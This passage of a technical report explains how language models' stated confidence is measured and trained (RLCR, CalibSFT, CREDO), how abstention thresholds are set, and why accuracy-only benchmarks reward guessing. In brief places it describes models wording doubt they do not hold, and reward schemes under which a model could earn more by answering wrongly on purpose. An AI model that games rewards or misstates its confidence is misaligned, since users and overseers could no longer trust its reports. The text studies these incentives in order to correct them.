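All of these tests use single questions, so they don't show how well an agent, a system that carries out a task of many steps on its own, can predict whether it will succeed. *Position* (2026) describes how to score forecasts that a model makes before it answers. Evaluators ask the model for its probability of success, let it try repeatedly, and apply a proper scoring rule. If the insurer's assistant forecasts a 90% chance of settling a claim correctly and succeeds in six of ten attempts, its average squared error is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.9² = 0.33. A forecast of 60% would have given an error of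 0.24.

The hard-easy effect suggests that agents will be overconfident about long tasks, because small chances of error at each step add up and make the whole task hard. But this is a guess based on results from single questions. During a long task, an agent could also notice and repair its mistakes, or become more committed to them.

### Cautious wording

Models express confidence in words as well as numbers. A phrase like "this is clearly covered" conveys more certainty than "this may be covered". In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording matches a model's own uncertainty, regardless of whether the answer is right. They used seven open models and five sets of difficult problems.

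For each step in a chain of thought, a second language model rated how decisive the wording was, from 0 to 1. The researchers then estimated the model's internal confidence in the step, also from 0 to 1, and computed

agreement = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|.

If the confidence expressed in a step's wording is rated 0.9 and the model's internal confidence is 0.6, the agreement is 0.7. Internal confidence was estimated in three ways: from token probabilities, from a method that combines activations with the confidence of earlier steps, and from how often the model wrote a consistent step when it continued from the same point ten times.

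How decisively a model worded its answers was a poor guide to their accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 6% of one set of expert questions correctly and 76% of a set of legal questions. The average decisiveness of its wording was 0.68 on the first set and 0.67 on the second.

To see what reasoning training does, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary assistants with versions that other researchers had trained on long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. These are the results on graduate-level science questions, using the estimate based on activations:

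| Model | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.64 |

The reasoning versions wrote many more phrases of doubt and self-correction, but their internal confidence did not fall. They had apparently learned from the examples to write like a careful thinker. An employee who reads "wait, let me check that" in the assistant's reasoning can't conclude from it that the model was unsure.

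Prompts that ask for honest wording improve the agreement between wording and confidence in ordinary models, but barely changed it in reasoning models. These measurements are uncertain, however. Across reasoning traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence estimated from token probabilities, but at only 0.10 with confidence estimated from repeated sampling. If these estimates measure different things, a model's uncertainty may not be a single quantity that its wording could match.

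### How post-training affects calibration

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text. As a result, the probabilities base models assign to answers are often well calibrated, according to *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026). Post-training optimizes for other goals. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites several studies in which training on human feedback changed a model's stated confidence while improving its performance on tasks. Michael and colleagues suggest that people's preference for confident answers may be one reason.

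Training with verifiable rewards does not correct exaggerated confidence, because the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average whether it states 30% or 100%.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured the effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open base model. They used questions that require facts from two paragraphs and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the information it needed. Training on correctness alone raised accuracy on such questions from 39.7% to 63.0%. Afterwards, the model's ECE and Brier score were both 0.37 and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that answers 63% of questions correctly and always claims to be certain would have the same figures.

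### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy is reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of how uncertain the answer is, and a confidence score q between 0 and 1. With a equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the reward is

a − (q − a)².

The first term rewards a correct answer, and the second subtracts the squared error that the Brier score averages. Suppose the model has a 0.3 chance of being right:

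| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.40 |

The honest report earns the most. In general, if the chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p² − (p − q)².

The second term disappears when q = p, so an honest report earns p². The model still has an incentive to answer correctly, because p² grows with p. If the model could give one answer with a 0.6 chance of being right or another with a 0.3 chance, honest reports would earn 0.36 for the first and 0.09 for the second.

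Training that rewarded calibration alone, and not correctness, would favour deliberately absurd answers with a stated confidence of 0, because these have a squared error of 0. If an answer has a 0.6 chance of being right and the model states a confidence of 0.6, the average squared error is 0.24. Damani and colleagues warn that some earlier methods carry this risk.

The same problem returns if the logarithmic score replaces the squared error. An honest report then earns, on average,

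p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

At p = 0.3 this is −0.31, less than the 0 the model would get for a deliberate error with a confidence of 0. The deliberate error scores higher on average than any honest answer whose chance of being right is below about 65%. A larger reward for correctness would lower that threshold but never eliminate it, because the logarithmic penalty grows without bound as a confidence score approaches 0 or 1. With a bounded score such as the Brier score, a large enough reward for correctness removes the incentive to make deliberate errors, and a reward of 1 is enough.

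### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

On questions like those in its training, the RLCR model was right 62.1% of the time, almost as often as the model Damani and colleagues trained on correctness alone. Its ECE was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the other model, and its AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.50. On six other question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science, its ECE was 0.21, compared with 0.46. That is a large improvement, but an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still too big for anyone to rely on the scores as stated.

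Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip its analysis of uncertainty, its ECE on familiar questions rose only from 0.03 to 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long. When they asked the other model to write such an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

The RLCR model's confidence scores were also more consistent with each other. Its scores for different answers to the same question added up to about 1 on familiar questions, as they should, but often to more than 1 on unfamiliar ones. Sampling several answers to a question and weighting each one's vote by its confidence score gave the right answer more often than a simple majority vote.

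After training on mathematics, RLCR had the same ECE (0.10) as a separate classifier that judged the other model's answers, but the classifier was better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). But the classifier requires a second model of the same size, and it did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar tasks.

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) and *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) later repeated the comparison with other models and question sets. The table shows each model's ECE before this training, after training on correctness alone, and after RLCR. The question sets differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

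| Study and model | Familiar: before | Correctness only | RLCR | Unfamiliar: before | Correctness only | RLCR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damani and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee, Llama-8B | 0.63 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
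| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

Training on correctness alone lowered the ECE on familiar tasks in every row and raised it on unfamiliar ones. This is probably because accuracy on familiar tasks rose towards already high confidence, while accuracy on unfamiliar tasks rose less or fell. So the common claim that this training damages calibration holds mainly for tasks unlike those in the training. RLCR gave the best result in every row, but the near-perfect 0.03 in the first row is an exception.

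The evidence on whether RLCR reduces accuracy is mixed. The mathematics shows that training for calibrated confidence does not reduce accuracy if it finds the best possible behaviour, but real training may not find it. In Lee and Lee's tests on familiar tasks, the Llama model was right 52.1% of the time after RLCR and 59.5% after training on correctness alone. For Qwen3-8B, the difference was less than one percentage point, and in Wang and colleagues' test, RLCR led to slightly higher accuracy.

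### Confidence scores that collapse onto a few values

Wang and colleagues explain why RLCR often leaves a model with only a few different confidence scores. They sampled ten responses to each training question from three open reasoning models not trained with RLCR. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers had high scores too. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces, so a model that rarely produces low scores gets few chances to learn when they are right.

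Take a question on which the model has a 0.3 chance of being right. Say it states 0.95 in 98% of its responses and 0.30 in the other 2%. The average squared error is 0.63 for a score of 0.95 and 0.21 for a score of 0.30, so the lower number is much better. But if training samples eight responses to the question, there is an 85% chance that none of them contains the lower number. Wang and colleagues prove that the average push towards a value equals

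(probability of stating it) × (its average reward − the average reward over all values).

For the score of 0.30, this is 0.02 × 0.41, or about 0.008. If the model had stated 0.30 half the time, the push would have been about 13 times as strong.

Even after RLCR, confidence scores vary too little with difficulty. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues also report that the model's AUROC did not improve during training. In their final tests, however, RLCR raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 on familiar tasks and from 0.66 to 0.69 on unfamiliar ones.

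*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found the same collapse on programming problems. It measures the collapse by the effective number of values, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of responses stating each value. A model that states 0.95 in 70% of its responses and 0.90 in the rest has 1/(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 1.7 effective values. Three training methods, including RLCR, each left fewer than ten effective values. Right and wrong answers then often have exactly the same score, so no threshold can separate them.

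### Proposed repairs

CalibSFT, the fix Wang and colleagues propose, teaches the model to use the whole range of scores before reinforcement learning starts. They sample 50 responses to each training question and give each response a target score halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 15 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 0.3, so right responses get a target of 0.65 and wrong ones get 0.15, which keeps the average target at 0.3. The model then trains on equal numbers of responses for each target value. It learns to give confidence scores from all of these responses but learns reasoning only from the right ones, so that it doesn't imitate bad arguments.

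With this preparation, RLCR's ECE on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on familiar tasks and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones, and accuracy rose slightly. Four other training methods also improved. A smaller test on Google's Gemma4-E2B cut the average ECE from 0.23 to 0.12. This is the most thorough test of the three repairs, with 16 question sets, but it covers only two small models. Without reinforcement learning, the preparation lowered AUROC on unfamiliar tasks from 0.66 to 0.61, so it isn't enough by itself.

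Fan and colleagues stop sampling the number altogether. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and computes

confidence = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low)).

This resembles P(True), except that the model is trained for it. The score can take any value between 0 and 1, and it doesn't vary between runs on the same text. Training can also adjust it directly towards its target, without relying on the model to generate a better number. Fan and colleagues report that this method had the best accuracy and calibration of those they compared on mathematics and code. One drawback is that a company can read the score only if it has access to token probabilities.

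In Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, the model gives one confidence score for its reasoning and another for its answer. If the answer is right, training penalises a difference between the two scores. If the answer is wrong, training penalises high confidence in the reasoning, in addition to RLCR's penalty for high confidence in the answer. On unfamiliar tasks, RL-ARC lowered the ECE from 0.22 to 0.17 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.28 to 0.19 for the Llama model. It also raised the Llama model's accuracy on familiar tasks from 52.1% to 56.7%, recovering much of what had been lost.

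Part of this gain may come from a bias towards low scores. With the extra penalties, a model no longer gets the highest reward by reporting its confidence honestly. If both penalties had a weight of 1, a model with a 0.5 chance of being right would get the highest reward by stating 0.4 for its answer and 0.2 for its reasoning. This bias helps as long as the model is overconfident, as these models were on unfamiliar tasks, but it would make an underconfident model worse.

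### What confidence training teaches

A model could learn to state accurate confidence scores by detecting its own uncertainty about each question or by learning which topics it usually gets right. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tried to tell these apart by training ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Unlike in RLCR, the models gave no chain of thought, and a probe read the prediction from their activations before they answered.

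For each question, the researchers compared the prediction with two quantities. Accuracy is the probability that the model gives to the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M,

where H is the entropy of the probabilities and M the number of options. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

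Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy on new topics (0.04). After training, their predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy, but often matched consistency more closely than accuracy. When Qwen3.5-9B trained on some medical subjects and predicted its accuracy on others, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. It gave high scores to many of the questions that it reliably got wrong.

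The result was the opposite for arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems. The same model's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on science or medicine, the predictions again followed consistency. The less an individual question resembled the training data, the closer the prediction was to consistency rather than accuracy.

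Yax and colleagues conclude that the models quickly learn to detect how settled their own answer is, which works on any subject. The models also learn, more slowly, how well they do on particular kinds of question, much as an outside observer could. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* supports the comparison with an observer, reporting that separately trained models can predict other models' correctness about as well as those models can themselves.

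These were small models answering from memory, so the result may not apply to large reasoning models trained with RLCR. Still, it fits Tan and colleagues' finding that consistent errors don't show up in a model's own uncertainty.

The choice of training questions therefore matters. If the insurer trained its assistant's confidence on home insurance questions and then started selling travel insurance, the scores for travel questions would probably reflect how consistently the assistant answered them. If the assistant had learned the wrong rule for cancelled flights and applied it every time, those answers would get high scores until the insurer added marked examples of them to the training.

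## When a system should decline to answer

The simplest way to act on a low confidence score is abstention: the customer reads "I don't know" or "please call us" instead of the answer. Unlike a safety refusal, the assistant abstains because its answer may be wrong, not because the request may be harmful. The insurer has to decide how low a score must be before its assistant declines.

### The threshold

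The right threshold depends on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose each right answer saves the insurer a phone call worth $5, and each wrong one costs $15 to correct. If the assistant declines, the customer calls, and the insurer is no better or worse off than without an assistant. In units of $5, a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs L = 3 and declining earns 0.

If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it earns on average

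p − L(1 − p).

This is more than 0 when

p > L / (1 + L).

The assistant should answer only if its chance of being right is above 0.5 when L = 1, 0.75 when L = 3, and 0.9 when L = 9. C. K. Chow worked out a rule of this kind in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an input instead of classifying it.

Scorer A, the calibrated scorer from the imaginary three, sorts the assistant's 980 permitted answers into groups with scores of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.46. The last four columns show what the insurer earns in total, for four values of L:

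| Groups answered | Coverage | Wrong, among answers given | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 100% | 15.3% | 830 | 680 | 380 | −520 |
| Top two | 87% | 9.4% | 770 | 690 | 530 | 50 |
| Top one | 61% | 5.0% | 570 | 540 | 480 | 300 |
| None | 0% | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At L = 3, the assistant should answer the top two groups, which contain 770 right answers and 80 wrong ones, earning 770 − 3 × 80 = 530. At L = 9, it should answer only the top group. Answering everything would lose 520, which is worse for the insurer than switching the assistant off.

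The formula works only with calibrated scores. Overconfident scorer C gives the same three groups 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.75, the assistant would answer everything and earn 380 instead of 530. The insurer could avoid this loss by testing thresholds on marked answers. C ranks the answers in the same order as A, so any threshold between 0.90 and 0.95 would earn the full 530. No threshold helps scorer B, which gives every answer 0.847. With B, the assistant answers everything at L = 3. At L = 9 it answers nothing, though it would have earned 300 with A.

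L can also differ between questions. Giving the wrong opening hours costs the insurer little, but wrongly assuring a customer that a policy covers flooding might cost $5,000. That makes L = 1,000 and puts the threshold at 99.9%. The insurer would need about 3,000 marked answers from a group, with no errors, to be reasonably sure that the group is that reliable. Having the assistant always decline such questions would be simpler.

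Declining may also cause a loss, for example if customers give up instead of calling. If that loss is d, the threshold falls to (L − d)/(1 + L). With L = 3 and d = 1, the assistant should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right.

### Trading coverage for fewer errors

Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers. A higher threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers the error rate if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. With scorer A, 15.3% of the insurer's answers are wrong at full coverage, 9.4% at 87% coverage and 5% at 61% coverage. Declining the same number of questions at random would leave the error rate at 15.3%.

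An error rate means little without the coverage, which is the share of questions the system answers. A system that answers only one easy question out of a hundred, and gets it right, has an error rate of zero.

In the example, each further cut in errors gives up more right answers than the last. Declining the bottom group avoids 70 wrong answers and gives up 60 right ones. Declining the middle group as well avoids only 50 more wrong answers and gives up 200 more right ones, or four for each error avoided. Even then, 30 of the 600 remaining answers are wrong. The insurer could pass the withheld answers to its claims specialist, but the specialist's time costs money. If the insurer wants a guaranteed error rate, conformal prediction can set the threshold so that the guarantee holds on average.

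The harm from declining may also fall mostly on particular customers. In the subgroup example, only 65% of the 100 travel insurance answers that A scores at 0.80 are right. If the insurer corrects the scores for each topic and keeps L at 3, the assistant declines all 100 travel questions. Total earnings rise from 530 to 570, but 65 travel customers no longer get the right answers the assistant had written.

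### Why pretraining produces guesses

A language model doesn't need a separate threshold if it says "I don't know" at the right times. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes models guess, and that the usual way of testing them discourages developers from correcting this.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that the share of birthdays seen only once in training data sets a minimum error rate, building on an estimator from Alan Turing. Suppose 1,000 sentences each give someone's birthday, and 200 of them are about people who appear only once. The next such sentence then has about a 20% chance of being about someone who hasn't appeared at all, and a model can only guess that person's birthday. Einstein's birthday appears in many texts, and large models rarely get it wrong.

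For birthdays, the theorem says that with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share of training examples that concern a person mentioned once, N is the number of examples and δ is again the model's departure from calibration. With s = 0.2, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the error rate must be at least 18%. With only 10,000 examples, the third term is about 0.9 and the theorem rules nothing out. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated models come close to the bound for large N, so it can't be much higher.

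Hallucination isn't inevitable, since a program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database and output "I don't know" for everything else. But pretraining would not produce such a program, so a model has to learn to decline mainly in post-training.

Deciding when to decline can be easier for a weaker model. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no ability in Māori can decline, while a model with some ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

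### How accuracy scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models count the share of right answers. This sets L to 0 in the formula, so the threshold is also 0 and any guess is worth making. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays would score about 2.7 points on average, while one that declines to answer would score none.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

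Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a separate test for hallucinations isn't enough, because a model that declines more often loses points on all the other tests. By contrast, they say, one test can stop a model from opening answers with "Certainly", since dropping the word doesn't lower any other score. Searching for documents doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. When a search finds nothing useful, a test that counts only right answers still rewards a guess.

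A comparison of two small OpenAI models from 2025 shows how much accuracy can hide. Kalai and colleagues report their results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three rows follow from the first three:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined | 52% | 1% |
| Right, among answers given | 46% | 24% |
| Points per 100 questions, L = 0 | 22 | 24 |
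| Points per 100 questions, L = 1 | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-thinking-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher once the penalty for a wrong answer, L, exceeds about 4% of the credit for a right one. At L = 1, where the penalty equals the credit, both models score lower than a program that declines every question.

The comparison doesn't show that scoring caused o4-mini's guesses, because the two models differ in many other ways. It also suggests that accuracy tests have limited influence on developers, since OpenAI released the newer model despite its slightly lower accuracy. The best evidence for a direct effect comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which builds the same incentive into training.

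### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state how much a wrong answer costs. The instructions would give a confidence target t and tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs

t / (1 − t)

points. This is the threshold formula in reverse. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 gives 3 and a target of 0.9 gives 9. (The preprint prints a penalty of 2 for the target of 0.75, but its own formula gives 3.) With a target of 0, the test becomes an ordinary accuracy test.

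Penalties for wrong answers predate the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, who mention several Indian entrance exams that use or have used them, along with earlier versions of the American SAT. Researchers had also used them in tests for hallucinations. The proposal differs because the penalty is stated in the question and added to established tests, such as the programming benchmark SWE-bench, instead of new ones.

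Stating the penalty for wrong answers makes comparisons between models fairer. If a test doesn't state it, a model that often declines to answer does well when the penalty is high and one that rarely declines does well when it is low, so the ranking depends on a number that no developer could know. If each question states the penalty, a single model can adjust how often it answers and do best at every penalty level.

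Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. The model has to give the most useful response that it is at least t confident in, which may be a less specific one, but it doesn't have to state a probability. Suppose the assistant's probabilities for the deductible (0.6 for $500, 0.3 for $250 and 0.1 for $1,000) match its real chances of being right. If t is 0.5, it should say $500. If t is 0.75, it should say that the deductible is either $250 or $500, which has a probability of 0.9. If t is 0.95, it should decline to answer.

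To check for behavioural calibration, evaluators can ask a model the same questions with different confidence targets. As the target rises, the model should decline more often and make fewer errors. A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Its code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lets others run a related test. The test asks four leading models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with different instructions about when to abstain.

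The proposal has some weaknesses. Ideally, the penalty for a wrong answer would match the harm it does in real use, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm varies with the question, application and user, so they accept targets that are somewhat arbitrary, or even random. An insurer knows its own costs better than a public test's designer does, so it could put its own target in the assistant's instructions. But a model that follows a stated target on exam questions may not do so in a long conversation about a damaged kitchen, and customers never mention a penalty.

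Marking every response as right, wrong or "I don't know" is also crude, as Kalai and colleagues admit. It treats an answer that overstates a deductible by $1 the same as one that overstates it by $1,000, and a biography with one false date the same as one that is entirely invented. It also leaves out other ways to deal with doubt, such as asking the customer which policy they mean.

Li, Yi and Chen (2025) criticise how hallucination is generally treated as a failure of factual accuracy. They argue that a fluent, persuasive answer can mislead users in ways that accuracy checks miss, and they want evaluators to consider this and the effects on society. The online shop's refund answer, which left out the 30-day limit, is a mild example. It could earn a full point at any target under Kalai and colleagues' scheme, because nothing in it is false. Grading answers for completeness, as well as penalising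 wrong ones, would fix this case.

### AA-Omniscience

One current benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), does penalise wrong answers. It has 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, which models answer from memory. Models are told that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but not how much better, so the test follows only part of Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

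A second language model sorts the responses into four groups. For a question about the heating value of coke, the right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong. A response that admits ignorance counts as declined, even if it goes on to suggest possible answers. The main result is

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions.

This is the rule with L = 1, so a model should answer whenever it has more than an even chance of being right. The benchmark also reports accuracy and a third measure:

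hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

The denominator is the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. The rate therefore shows how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give the right one, not the share of its answers that are wrong.

Abstaining lowers the hallucination rate even when the model would have answered correctly. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model got wrong or declined. A model that answers 100 questions and gets 60 right and 40 wrong has a hallucination rate of 100% and a net score (right answers minus wrong ones) of 20. If it declines 30 of the questions it would have got wrong, the rate falls to 10/40, or 25%, and the net score rises to 50. If it also declines 30 it would have got right, the rate falls to 10/70, or 14%, but the net score drops back to 20. A model that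 declines every question has a hallucination rate of 0% and a net score of 0.

In the first edition, a model that declined every question would have come fourth on net score, because only three of the 36 models scored above 0. The most cautious model still attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later edition could halve the penalty, which would lower the threshold to one third.

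Models have improved a great deal since then. The best net score in the first edition was 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, and the leader still has 54. Each of the three measures has a different leader:

- Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. Claude Opus 5.5 has 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 has 46.
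- Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%.
- Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Gemini 4 Carbon has 11%.

By these formulas, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% mean that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it must have got 22% wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Argon has a very low hallucination rate but not one of the three highest net scores, so it must have got fewer than half the questions right.

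Which model is best therefore depends on the cost of an error. The table gives points per 100 questions:

| | L = 0 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 54 | 45 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | 2 |

Fable 5.1 comes out ahead only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the reward for a right one. But the questions didn't state a penalty, and Fable 5.1 might decline far more often if they stated a penalty of 3.

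The benchmark is weak evidence of how often either model would mislead the insurer's customers, because it tests memory, whereas the assistant works from the customer's documents. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 generated the original questions in English and kept only those that were hard enough for leading models. Jackson and colleagues warn that this might favour models from the GPT-5 family. They also found that different models led in different fields, so an overall score is a poor guide to performance on insurance.

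### The choice between answering and declining inside a model

A model may answer a question even though its activations contain signs that it should decline. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that determine whether it answers or declines. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, some answerable and some not. Some of the unanswerable questions have no definite answer, while others come with a passage or set of documents that lacks the necessary information, as when a search misses the clause needed to answer an insurance question.

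The researchers measured each model's preference just before it wrote its first token. They compared the most probable token that would begin an admission of ignorance, such as the start of "Don't know" or "Unsure", with the most probable of all other tokens:

margin = ln(P(best answering token) / P(best declining token)).

A positive margin means the model leans towards answering. On one unanswerable question, an open Qwen model had a margin of 3.25, so the top answering token was about 26 times as probable as the top declining one. This measure matched what the models then wrote in 97.6% of cases.

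The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.81. But with a threshold of 0, the models leaned towards answering 30% of the unanswerable test questions and towards declining 32% of the answerable ones. Moving the threshold would have reduced one kind of error only by increasing the other.

To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each attention head, which carries information between positions in the text, and to each processing block between the heads. A gate at 1 leaves a part unchanged and a gate at 0 switches it off. They first tuned all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then pushed every gate towards 1 and, in a separate run, towards 0. Most gates moved with the push. The few that resisted belonged to parts that matter for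 the decision, about 5% of the parts in a typical model.

A model processes text in layers, one after another, and the parts that favour answering tend to sit in earlier layers than those that favour declining. When a model wrongly leaned towards answering, its margin in favour of answering rose until about 90% of the way through the layers, then fell too little to drop below 0. When it correctly leaned towards declining, the margin also rose at first, but fell sharply after about 80% of the way. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models often register that a question is unanswerable, but that this signal comes too late and is too weak.

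Strengthening the late parts only partly solves the problem. When the researchers amplified them by up to three times, the models wrongly answered 20% of the unanswerable questions instead of 30%, but wrongly declined 42% of the answerable ones instead of 32%. Amplifying the early parts had the opposite effect. Even with the late parts amplified a thousandfold, the models still answered some unanswerable questions.

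Switching off the parts that favour answering unexpectedly made the models answer more often. It also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, with AUROC falling by 0.17 on average. These parts apparently help the model identify which questions it can answer, as well as making it more likely to answer them.

Measuring what the important parts contribute to the margin works better than amplifying those parts. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on these contributions, and it chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the margin alone. Needless abstentions fell from 32% of answerable questions to 13%. The share of unanswerable questions that the system would still answer must have fallen much less, from 30% to about 25%. On two question sets that the classifier hadn't trained on, the gain over the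 margin averaged 7 percentage points instead of 12.

Semantic entropy, by contrast, was at best slightly better than guessing on these questions, with an average AUROC between 0.42 and 0.60 depending on the model. How much a model's answers vary is evidently not a reliable sign of whether a question has an answer.

An insurer that runs an open model could train a classifier like this on its own questions, using cases where the search found the relevant clause and cases where it didn't. But Nguyen and colleagues studied only questions that can't be answered from the available information, not wrong answers to answerable ones. If the search returns last year's policy schedule, the prompt contains a deductible, so the assistant has no basis for declining, even though the figure may be out of date.

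## Statistical guarantees from conformal prediction

An insurer that picks a threshold from a calibrated score depends on the calibration being right. Conformal prediction instead uses marked examples to set a threshold that keeps the average error rate below a limit the insurer chooses, such as 10%. The limit holds even if the scores are overconfident or almost useless, but with poor scores the assistant has to decline more questions or delete more text to stay within it.

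### Setting the threshold

The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a scoring method that is already fixed and a set of marked examples that played no part in building it. The simplest use is conformal abstention, which Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) presented in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*. Suppose the insurer wants at most 10% of questions to receive a wrong answer, and the assistant gives an answer only if its score is above the threshold. A basic procedure has four steps:

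1. The claims specialist marks 99 past answers as right or wrong.
2. For each one, the developers find the safe threshold, the lowest threshold at which the customer would not have received a wrong answer. For a right answer this is 0. For a wrong answer it is the answer's own score.
3. They sort the 99 safe thresholds and take the 90th smallest.
4. The assistant uses that value as its threshold for new questions.

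The guarantee's only assumption is exchangeability, which means that the 99 marked questions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new question's safe threshold is unknown, but it is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the hundred thresholds. If it is among the lowest 90, it is no higher than the threshold in use, so the customer doesn't get a wrong answer. The probability of this is at least 90/100, since ties can only raise it. The guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the scores.

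With n marked examples and a permitted error rate α, the developers take the safe threshold at rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With eight examples and a limit of 10%, the rank would be 9, and there is no ninth example, so the assistant would have to decline everything. Nine examples are enough for a limit of 10%, and 99 for a limit of 1%.

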